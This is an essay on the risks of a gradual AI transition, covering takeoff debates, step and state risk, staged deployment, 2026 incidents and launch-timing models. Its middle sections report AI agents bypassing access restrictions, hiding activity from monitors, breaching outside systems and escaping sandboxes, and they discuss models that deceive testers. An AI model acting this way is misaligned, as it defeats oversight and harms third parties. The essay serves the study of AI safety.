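# The distinct risks of a gradual AI transition

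## What a gradual AI transition is and why some people object to it

A gradual AI transition is a change to a world with very capable artificial intelligence that happens in many small steps, either because the technology develops that way or because people deliberately keep it to that pace. Writers on AI risk usually contrast it with an abrupt transition, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months, weeks or days. Many of them think a gradual transition is safer because people can learn from each stage before the next begins. Critics reply that a gradual transition has its own dangers. They argue that it exposes the world to risk for longer, gives more companies and governments time to build powerful systems, and may lead people to hand over control in steps so small that nobody ever decides to do it.

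Part of the disagreement comes from the word "gradual", which has at least four meanings. Capability may grow without jumps, the transition may take a long time, developers or governments may divide deployment into stages, or authority over decisions may pass to AI a little at a time. A transition can be gradual in one of these senses and abrupt in another. For example, if AI capability, on some measure, doubled every four months, it would grow without jumps, yet after three years the systems would score about 500 times as high as when they started.

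### Four senses of "gradual"

People who expect smooth growth usually argue that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so somebody should build the worse version first. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Applied to AI, it implies that systems slightly less capable than the most powerful kind should come earlier, and that they should already be strong enough to transform economies and armies.

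Growth that is smooth on one measure can still produce a sudden change on another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano disputed this point at length in a written exchange in 2021. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that can conceal its actions from the people running it. Going from 95 percent concealment to 100 percent is a modest gain in skill, but the AI's conduct could change all at once, because the risk of being caught would no longer give it a reason to behave well.

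How long the transition takes is a separate question. "Takeoff" usually means the period between roughly human-level AI and AI that far exceeds people in almost every area. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, call it slow if it lasts years or decades and fast if it lasts months or less. They also suggest another endpoint, when AI does almost all economically productive work, and the choice of endpoint can greatly affect whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, finds both the start and the end of the period hard to define. The start is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work, and the end is "superintelligence". She prefers to measure takeoff by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human rate, will fit into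 one calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers.

On the fast view that Cotra describes, AI improves its own software until it is vastly superhuman within months, and then produces technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI must first also automate the physical side of its own production, and the world becomes unrecognizable over a matter of years, which is still very quick by the standards of earlier technology.

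Writers have often used "slow takeoff" to mean smooth growth, which has caused a lot of confusion. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* points out that smooth growth may well take less calendar time than abrupt growth, because AI contributes to AI research throughout instead of only near the end. In an example from a reader's reply to that post, the first transformative AI takes 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> arithmetic operations to train and superintelligence takes 10<sup>34</sup>. Developers might cover that roughly threefold increase in a year, even if they had needed decades to reach the first. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares smooth takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. In Tom Davidson's model, which the post discusses, growth is smooth, but AI still goes from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic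 value, to all of them in only about three years.

Staging differs from both because somebody has to choose it. A developer or a government divides development or deployment into steps and decides before each one whether to continue. Staging is compatible with rapid progress. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom concludes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that under many of his assumptions it is best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

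Finally, authority can shift to AI at its own pace. A company might let AI draft its contracts, later let it choose suppliers, and later still let it set budgets, with managers reviewing less each year. This could happen without any improvement in the software, and a leap in capability need not immediately change who makes decisions. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI soon but think AI will transform the world much later, which implies slow adoption.

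### Step risk, state risk and hazard rate

The objections rely on two terms from Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence* (2014), "step risk" and "state risk". *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains both. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and the world faces it once. A state risk comes from being in a condition, and it grows for as long as the condition lasts. Asteroids are the entry's example of a state risk. If nobody can deflect them, one of a given size is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk" in *The Precipice*.

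Bostrom illustrates the pair with a heart patient. Without an operation, the patient has a small risk of dying each day, which adds up over time. The operation carries a much larger risk all at once, but if it goes well, the patient will have many healthier years. Waiting may allow a more skillful surgeon to operate, but the patient spends more days with a bad heart.

A hazard rate measures that daily danger as the chance, per unit of time, that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. *A simple model of AI deployment risk* takes 0.1 percent a year as an illustrative rate of human extinction from causes other than the AI in question. Over a century, that rate adds up to a chance of about 9.5 percent. Two transitions with the same hazard rate can therefore carry very different total risks if one lasts ten times as long. A later section covers the mathematics of how this risk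 accumulates.

It therefore matters whether AI poses a step risk or a state risk. *State vs. step risk* treats AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step risk, and concludes that there is no general presumption for or against prolonging the transition, because the total danger does not usually depend on how long the step takes. Somebody who accepts this can welcome delay whenever it makes the transition safer. Critics of gradualism in effect reject the classification, or at least say that it is incomplete. On their view, a ten-year takeoff itself carries state risk, because the world spends those ten years with powerful systems that people only partly understand and with competitors close behind the leader. Bostrom's paper gives some support to the idea that the transition may not be a single step. His models assume a single launch, but he concedes that there may instead be a spread-out process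 of advances, deployments and integration into the economy. He thinks the same trade-offs should carry over to that case.

A world is multipolar when several competitors have advanced AI and none can dominate the rest. The opposite is a world in which one developer or state has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Takeoff speed affects which of these comes about. Cotra points out that if AI compresses a century of weapons research into six months, a six-month lead could be decisive. The same lead would matter much less if progress were slower. Cotton-Barratt and Ord add that in a slow takeoff, commercial developers would probably license out copies of their systems and competitors would have time to catch up. A slow takeoff therefore makes a multipolar world more likely, so anyone judging a slow takeoff also needs a view on multipolar worlds.

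### The debate over which speed is better

Cotton-Barratt and Ord observed that people had argued a lot about which speed of takeoff was more likely but little about which was more desirable. They favored slow takeoff, mainly because it would allow far more safety work to get done. They concluded that people with any influence over events should generally push for a slow takeoff, but that technical safety researchers should focus on fast takeoff scenarios, where less work would get done and each extra piece would therefore matter more.

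Safety researchers had disliked neuromorphic AI, which imitates the brain, because its workings would be hard to understand and control. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested that this opacity might also make it harder for a system to improve itself rapidly, and so make a fast takeoff less likely. In that case, neuromorphic designs might be preferable after all. They also wrote that multipolar outcomes would keep something closer to the existing balance of power, at least in the short term, and would depend less on any single system behaving well, but they thought it unclear whether such outcomes were good overall. Several later objections start from that uncertainty.

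The better-known debate was about prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Robin Hanson argued the gradualist side in 2008 and Christiano took it up ten years later. Christiano proposed an economic test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, so a slow takeoff would include a period of extraordinary but survivable growth before growth became explosive.

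In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that the transition probably will not be gradual. He expected ordinary economic growth of about 5 percent a year to continue until an AI killed everyone. He accepted that weaker systems would come first but denied that their effect on the world would be proportionate to their abilities. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little when approval and distribution take up most of the time. Chimpanzees share most of the design of the human brain but have had far less than a tenth of the human impact. Christiano had already answered the chimpanzee example by arguing that AI developers select for usefulness and evolution did not, so the usefulness of AI should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had still shown that a small change in design can open up a huge range of abilities at once, and that developers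 might stumble on a similar change.

That exchange was about which kind of takeoff to expect. The answer limits what anyone can sensibly prefer, because nobody can choose a long takeoff if the technology permits only a short one. But Christiano could be right about the four-year doubling and those four years could still be terrible. By 2020, some people already held the more qualified view that slow takeoff looks safer overall, but not unambiguously so. Engineers who move in small steps are more likely to catch a fault before it becomes a catastrophe. However, many small steps, each with a small risk, may be no safer in total than one large step to the same point, and people who have lived with harmless AI for years may come to dismiss every warning.

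### What the objections attack

Five objections to a gradual transition have since taken shape, and they do not share a target.

- A longer transition keeps the world in a dangerous condition for longer, so that risk accumulates; this counts against a long takeoff, and against staging wherever the stages add time.
- Extra time lets more developers join the race, which puts pressure on all of them to cut corners; the target is again a long takeoff.
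- Dangerous capabilities spread from their first holders to many others while the transition lasts, which counts against a long takeoff and against any staging plan in which each stage ends with a wide release.
- Rival armed powers spend more years side by side with advanced AI, none of them secure, and so have more occasions for war; this one attacks a long takeoff in a multipolar world.
- People may hand decisions to AI in steps that each look harmless and end up without control, with no single crossing at which anyone could have refused; here the target is the piecemeal transfer of authority, which could happen in a takeoff of almost any length.

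None of these problems is a direct objection to smooth growth in capability, but smooth growth makes some of them harder to deal with. Before the first nuclear test, physicists could ask whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, because there was one event to ask about and one moment at which to call it off. A long run of modest improvements to AI systems has no such moment. Someone can also accept most of the list and still favor staging, as long as the stages are short. Bostrom takes this kind of position, with a quick advance and a brief pause.

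Of the four senses, smooth growth seems to describe current AI progress best. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom takes seriously a continuous process of incremental advances with no launch date. Even on the fast view that Cotra describes on Planned Obsolescence, cognitive capability climbs rapidly but smoothly from 2026 through 2029. But that rapid climb gives little support to the idea that the transition will be long.

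## What people can learn from a transition in stages, and whether they act on it

The case for moving in stages is that people can learn about stronger AI systems from the faults of weaker systems that can't do great harm, and change course before the stronger ones are built. This benefit is lost if nobody notices the faults, if only weak systems could have them, or if everyone understands the lesson but nobody acts on it.

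### Why learning during the transition might help

Safety researchers often have to guess what kind of AI system they are trying to make safe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff would remove much of this guesswork, because researchers would spend part of it with a far better idea of the threat, which could make their work several times more valuable. They gave even more weight to public concern. Once people saw AGI as imminent, society might support safety work as strongly as it supports work on climate change, and the total amount of work might grow hundreds of times over. Some research has to happen in sequence because one result suggests the next experiment, and adding people who work in parallel cannot fully replace that. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected the amount of extra work to make up for this, and a slower takeoff would also leave time for more work in sequence.

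If a slow takeoff is worth having, it might even be worth building AGI sooner to get one. A 2023 forum post, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, sets out this argument without fully accepting it. The post reconstructs the view of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who had written that many people at the company thought the safest combination was a slow takeoff and short timelines (the time until AGI arrives).

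The paper conceded that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be safer still, but argued that a long wait makes a slow takeoff less likely. In 2023 only a handful of companies were at the frontier, all of them Western, and most of them accepted that AI was risky. Training a large model took so much computing power that everyone could tell who was doing it. These conditions made coordination easier than it might ever be again. A long wait could also build up an overhang, in which chips and money accumulate until somebody applies them all at once and capability jumps.

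This argument works only if a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. The post argues that it is, because researchers could experiment on very powerful systems, regulators tend to respond to things that already exist, and the public would adapt to AI by using it. One reader who replied to the post guessed that better algorithms matter about as much as better chips, and estimated on that basis that a pause which gained six months now would lose about three months later. On those figures, a pause is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is worth more than two months today. Another reader thought it was worth ten months. Nobody has measured this value, but Bostrom's model of safety progress in different phases, covered in the next section, shows how much depends on it.

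A more basic objection in the same discussion was that companies have little control over the speed of a takeoff. They can make it start sooner, but if it is fast anyway, they have given up time for no benefit.

OpenAI calls its version of learning in stages iterative deployment. The company releases a model, studies how people use it and applies the lessons to the next one. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) presents this as a way to avoid "one shot to get it right" scenarios. People and institutions would have time to understand the technology, regulate it and adapt the economy while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI expected the transition to go quickly in its final stages even if it started slowly. It also said it would change its plans significantly if the dangers of continued release came to outweigh the benefits.

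OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explained in 2025 why the company's attitude to release had changed. OpenAI now saw AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so deployment helps safety. The company had previously pictured AGI as a sudden jump, which people could practice for only by treating existing systems with far more caution than their abilities seemed to need. It had followed that reasoning when it initially withheld its early language model GPT-2. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* adds that empirical study of safety could inform a decision on whether the whole field should slow down.

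The 2025 statement drew criticism over the burden of proof. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, said it tilted the company toward releasing models unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went further, arguing in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, people should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that. The disagreement depends mainly on whether anyone can learn how to avoid extinction without experimenting on systems fairly close to the dangerous kind. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's point about nearsighted research suggests that this would be hard, but OpenAI's approach requires the early failures to be small enough to survive.

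### Whether weak systems show the faults of strong ones

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which, by the company's own account, it learned from an early stage and acted on what it learned. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored internal use of a model built to work alone on a problem for very long periods, and the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not caught. One user told the model to report a result only on an internal channel, but it followed conflicting instructions that came with the task, got around the restrictions on outside access and posted the result publicly. In another incident, it disguised part of its activity to get past an automatic check.

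OpenAI withdrew access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to retain its instructions better over long tasks, and it added a monitor that evaluates a whole sequence of actions, because actions that look acceptable individually may not look acceptable together. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The company then restored limited access.

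This is good evidence that limited use can reveal faults that tests miss. It is less encouraging about how far lessons from weaker models apply to stronger ones. OpenAI's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier. Anyone who had watched only those models could have concluded that the barriers were sound, because the models were not persistent enough to find the holes that a more capable model later exposed. This is an argument for small steps, since a smaller step should reveal each new fault at a lower level of ability. It is also a reason not to put much trust in a long clean record. OpenAI acknowledged the general point in a 2025 statement, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

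OpenAI also had some luck in this case. It knew what the model was trying to do because the model had written it down, both in comments to the user and in its reasoning. A system that can tell when people are testing it, and that has some reason to hide its intentions, would leave no such record. It might behave well in every test and throughout a limited release, then behave differently once it had wider access, like the AI in Yudkowsky's example from Section 1, whose conduct changes once it can conceal everything it does. Staging helps least with a system like that. If a safe system and a deceptive one would both pass a test, passing it, or 50 others like it, should not change anybody's estimate of which one they have.

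Smooth growth is a partial answer, because if systems get better at concealment gradually, there should be a period when they try to hide things and often fail. The disguised step in OpenAI's example was perhaps an early and clumsy case, since the model hid it from the automatic check but described it openly to the user. Whether such a period helps depends on how long it lasts and how people respond to the attempts they catch. If developers train a model until they no longer see it hiding anything, they may have made it honest or just better at hiding.

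The 2023 forum post relies partly on another way of carrying safety forward, in which each generation of AI helps align the next, as GPT-5 might help align GPT-6 in the post's example. The argument depends on the assumptions that checking alignment research is much easier than doing it, and that AI too narrow to be dangerous can do much of the work. A reader doubted the first assumption because they saw no workable way to measure the true abilities of a system smarter than its examiners. If checking gets harder with each generation, the method could work several times and then fail, with little warning from the earlier successes.

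### Whether harmless steps make people careless

Even reliable warnings do no good if people have learned to ignore them. The best-known study of how this happens is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board, because a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed. After earlier flights, engineers had found damage to these seals that the design was not supposed to allow. But the shuttles had come back safely, so engineers and managers came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk, and each decision to fly became the standard for judging the next one. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". On her account, the people involved mostly followed their procedures, but those procedures had gradually come to allow damage that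 the original design ruled out.

Staging sets up a similar series of decisions. Before each step, people compare the latest problems with those that did no harm last time, and they are often the same people who approved the last step. The public could become more cautious about AI or less. People might come to see it like nuclear power, which everybody assumes needs heavy safety measures, perhaps after a serious accident. Or they might treat it like a pocket calculator, whose answers almost nobody checks. If people come to depend on AI in that way, they will be less willing to cut back on it, and warnings will sound alarmist, as some already feared in 2020.

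This loss of alarm is partly reasonable, because harmless steps are evidence that there is no dangerous threshold ahead. But the risk from the next step can rise even as that evidence accumulates. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 1/2 chance of a dangerous threshold somewhere in the next 20 steps of capability, and that it is equally likely to be at any of them. The chance that the first step crosses it is 1/2 × 1/20, or 1 in 40. The chance that the first ten steps pass without harm is 3/4, because the threshold might not exist (1/2) or might lie in the second ten steps (1/4). If those ten steps do pass without harm, the chance that there is any threshold falls from one-half to one-third, but the chance that the next step crosses it rises to (1/40) ÷ (3/4), or 1 in 30.

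So people can be right to worry less about AI in general even when they should worry slightly more about the next model. This result assumes that danger begins at a threshold. If the risk were the same at every step, ten safe steps would be a good reason to expect the eleventh to be safe. *Challenger*'s managers treated the shuttle's seals roughly as if the risk were the same on every flight. But the launch morning was much colder than that of any earlier flight, and cold made the seals stiff, so the earlier safe flights were weaker evidence than the managers thought.

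### What the companies did in 2026

Some of the steps did cause harm in 2026, so people had real accidents to argue from. In July, many of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) gained unauthorized access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began in an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking, and that it involved an unreleased model. OpenAI disclosed the breach on July 21. The day before, the company had published its account of the long-running model, reporting no serious circumvention of the new safeguards since it restored access.

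Anthropic had similar trouble. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, both companies disclosed that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

The Hugging Face breach fits the usual argument for iterative deployment poorly. OpenAI learned from it, but the fault appeared in internal testing rather than through public use of a product. That supports careful stages within a laboratory more than early release. Some of the harm also fell on an organization that had not agreed to take part in the experiment. OpenAI later reviewed its models' past activity, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity linked to its agents.

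On August 18 OpenAI announced that it was slowing down. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on the company's own scale of dangerous capabilities. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. OpenAI planned tighter security for its research environments, wider monitoring of its models' written reasoning and more alignment research. By its own account, it stopped training aimed at deployment for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic wrote on August 31 that it too had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

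OpenAI had to stop again within a month. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws. The company repaired the flaws, cut off internet access for training and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down agents. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while also hiding their activity from its monitors.

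This is the kind of learning that defenders of staging hope for, and it went beyond the original fault. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds a reason for caution. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reported on a pilot review they had carried out earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products. When they published their report, they had not verified the fixes, and training had been running again for three weeks.

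In late September, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes a wider push within the industry to slow the development of increasingly autonomous systems until safety measures caught up. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the model not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. These faults of conduct resemble those behind the earlier incidents. A company that had grown used to such behavior might have released the model anyway, so the decision is evidence against a simple story of normalization.

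The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, less than seven weeks after training resumed. Bloomberg reported that the new model follows users' directions more closely when it makes slides and spreadsheets. That improvement is welcome, but it doesn't show that the model will stay within its authority when it acts alone. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it is the first that OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests before releasing the model to ordinary paying subscribers.

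OpenAI said in its 2023 statement that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the risks came to outweigh the benefits. It evidently does not think this has happened, and competition gives it a reason to hope it hasn't. Bloomberg described a heated battle with Anthropic for business customers, and the launch came days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. A later section covers how competitive pressure affects safety pledges.

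### The White House accord

The federal government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for artificial intelligence in general.) Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the meeting but did not sign.

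The signatories promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and to ensure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Each company must also have an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator to check independently, and a board committee to receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the text, including the statement that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

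These promises address the failures of the summer, but they do not oblige any company to stop training or withhold a model, whatever the auditor finds. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes, it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither establishes a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply while holding their models to quite different standards, at least until the signatories agree on common ones.

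There is a precedent. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) recalls that President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023. Those commitments did not prevent the incidents of 2026. The same law firm notes a difficulty for any agreement among rivals. The signatories are to meet regularly to set standards, which may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development. (Proposals to pace AI development belong to a later section.)

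The accord now has some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a December 3 meeting to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by December 31, 2026. By that date they are also to announce how they will introduce their internal controls, and by January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls in place. The board committees "will aim" to meet by January 31 as well. Outsiders can now at least tell whether a company has missed a deadline, though the administration has announced no penalty for missing one.

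Trump also created an interagency Super Intelligence Force on October 4 and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the beginning of February. The agenda for its first meeting, at the end of October, included how existing liability laws might apply to AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has opened an investigation of several leading companies, and Baker Botts expects the commission to compel testimony and documents. The commission has legal powers that the accord lacks, but it is investigating whether companies used unfair or deceptive practices, which is a narrower question than whether a company should train its next model.

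### Voters and Congress

Cotton-Barratt and Ord predicted that concern about AI safety would spread through society as the technology came closer, and it did. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the November midterm elections in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the question combined two issues, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, which people often oppose because of their demand for electricity and water. Somebody who votes against a data center is not necessarily worried about agents escaping from a laboratory, and may do nothing to increase safety research.

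Congress has produced many bills on frontier AI safety but, so far, no law. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's two authors is rewriting it to cover AI systems that help build their successors, and that the other has not yet agreed to the changes. It also describes a new caucus of more than two dozen House members that intends to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump remains president and has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation.

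The AI Kill Switch Act was a quick response to the Hugging Face breach, but it might well not have applied to that breach. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after certain incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents that occur within structured testing. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began inside such a test, with an unreleased model. In late November the bill was still in committee.

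### Did the warnings work?

One can read these events as a success for learning in stages. The incidents alarmed people but, as far as anyone has reported, did no irreversible damage. OpenAI slowed its training within weeks of the first disclosure. It later looked for further weaknesses and repaired those it found, and it abandoned a release because of the model's conduct. Outside evaluators examined its internal systems and published unwelcome findings. None of this could have happened if AI had jumped straight from harmless chatbots to systems far beyond human ability.

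On the other reading, the responses were brief and voluntary. OpenAI decided when to stop, what to repair and when to restart. The stoppages lasted about two weeks in August and 11 days in September, and the August measures did not prevent the September incident. By mid-November the company was selling a model that it rated more dangerous in one respect than any it had released before, and the government had obtained promises that nobody could enforce.

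The short pauses are weaker evidence for this second reading than they appear. If a fault takes 11 days to fix, an 11-day pause is long enough, and a longer one would only have been symbolic. But the company that judged the fault fixed was losing money each day it waited, and the outside reviewers who might have confirmed its judgment had not checked the repairs. The evidence from 2026 is therefore fairly good that developers notice faults of this kind and make engineering changes in response, but much weaker that a warning can change the overall pace of development. All the repairs that year were small sacrifices compared with giving up a lead over rivals or leaving a profitable model unreleased for years, which a more serious fault might require.

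## How a longer transition accumulates risk

People need time to learn, but if each year of a gradual transition carries some risk of catastrophe, the accumulated risk of a long transition can outweigh the value of what they learn. Nobody knows the real figures, but simple arithmetic shows which ones matter and roughly how large they would have to be for that to happen.

### Ten small steps in place of one leap

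Suppose that moving to very capable AI in a single leap carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and that developers divide the leap into ten equal steps. If nothing else changes, each step carries a risk of about 1.05 percent. Each decision therefore looks far safer than the single leap, but the risk over all ten steps is still 10 percent.

Splitting the transition into steps reduces the total risk only if people use what they learn between steps. Suppose the lessons from each step make the next one 20 percent less risky. The first step still carries a 1.05 percent risk, but the tenth carries 0.14 percent, and the total falls to about 4.6 percent. If the reduction is 10 percent per step, the total is about 6.6 percent.

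These are net figures, because each step also produces a more capable system, which may be more dangerous to begin with. If that danger grows by 25 percent per step, a 20 percent reduction from learning only cancels the increase (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), and the total is 10 percent again. Learning therefore has to reduce the risk faster than new capabilities raise it.

Suppose the steps also add ten years to the transition, and the world faces an extra hazard during those years. An extra hazard of about 0.58 percent a year would cancel the whole gain from learning, or 0.37 percent a year with the weaker learning. If developers took the same ten steps in two years, it would take an extra hazard of about 2.9 percent a year to cancel the gain. The objection therefore applies much more to slow stages than to quick ones.

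### How long it pays to wait

The same comparison gives a best time to launch. Suppose people can launch a very powerful AI system whenever they choose, and let T be the number of years they wait. While they wait, some other catastrophe may happen, at a constant hazard rate h. A successful launch ends that hazard, because the AI then helps people prevent such catastrophes. The launch itself may end in disaster. That risk starts at p<sub>0</sub>, and safety work reduces it at a rate k. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

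S(T) = e<sup>−hT</sup> × (1 − p(T)), where p(T) = p<sub>0</sub> × e<sup>−kT</sup>.

Waiting a little longer reduces the launch risk, which adds to the chance of success at a rate of kp. It also exposes the world to the hazard, which subtracts from that chance at a rate of h(1 − p). Waiting pays as long as kp is larger than h(1 − p), and the two are equal when

p = h / (h + k).

People should therefore launch as soon as the launch risk has fallen to this level. This takes (1/k) × ln[p<sub>0</sub>(h + k)/h] years, or no time if the risk is already low enough.

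Suppose an immediate launch carries a 20 percent risk, and safety work reduces that risk at a rate of 20 percent a year. If waiting carries a hazard of 1 percent a year, the best wait is about 7.2 years, by which time the launch risk has fallen to 4.8 percent. The overall chance of survival is then about 89 percent, compared with 80 percent for an immediate launch. If the hazard is 2 percent a year, the best wait is only 3.9 years, and the chance of survival is 84 percent. At 5 percent a year, launching immediately is best.

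Waiting too long can be worse than not waiting. If each year of waiting carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, a ten-year wait would reduce the launch risk to less than 3 percent. But the world would have an 18 percent chance of not surviving until the launch, so its overall chance of survival would be slightly lower than with an immediate launch.

The best wait is short if safety work is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon finished. With a 20 percent initial risk and a 1 percent annual hazard, the best wait is zero if k, the rate of safety progress, is 4 percent a year or less. It is almost eight years if k is 10 percent, and under five if k is 50 percent.

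Only the part of the hazard that a successful launch would remove belongs in h. If war between nuclear powers would be just as likely after the launch as before, delay doesn't add to the total danger of war. People who believe this should be willing to wait longer than people who think powerful AI would make such wars almost impossible.

Binder published a model of this trade-off in 2021, which Bostrom cites as earlier work. In the model, people should launch once the yearly percentage growth in the chance that the system is safe is no higher than the hazard rate. If launch risk falls exponentially, this is the same rule as the one above. With a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and a launch risk that falls by 10 percent a year, people should wait until the launch risk is about 1 percent. The model also implies that people should eventually launch, however dangerous the system, because a constant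 hazard makes extinction certain in the long run. This need not follow if people can reduce the hazard without AI.

The launch risk that the rule allows depends on who applies it. A government that fears a nuclear attack might estimate the hazard to its own survival at 1 percent a year. It would then accept a launch risk of about 9 percent, nine times what humanity should accept. Binder worried that sharing a safety technique could therefore backfire. If the technique reduced the launch risk from 12 percent to 8 percent, the government would launch at once. But without the technique, it would have launched within three years anyway, at a risk of about 9 percent. Sharing does harm in this example only if something, such as a treaty or a more careful rival, would have stopped the government in the meantime.

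### Bostrom's timing model

In a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom considers how to maximize the life expectancy of people alive today. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would die so rarely that their life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 97 percent. At a 96 percent risk, for example, life expectancy would be 4 percent of 1,400 years, or 56 years.

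A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a 2.5 percent risk of death each year, and a successful launch would remove nearly all of that risk. If safety work reduces the launch risk by 10 percent a year, Bostrom finds that people should launch immediately when the initial risk is 5 percent, but wait 8 months when it is 20 percent, 9.4 years when it is 50 percent and 15.5 years when it is 95 percent. As in the simpler model, he finds the longest waits at intermediate rates of safety progress.

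He then accounts for how people might value their extra years. Caring less about the distant future usually makes it better to wait, because the centuries after a successful launch count for less. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, impatient people will want it sooner. People may also value the first extra decades of life more than later ones, which makes them more cautious about risking the years they already have.

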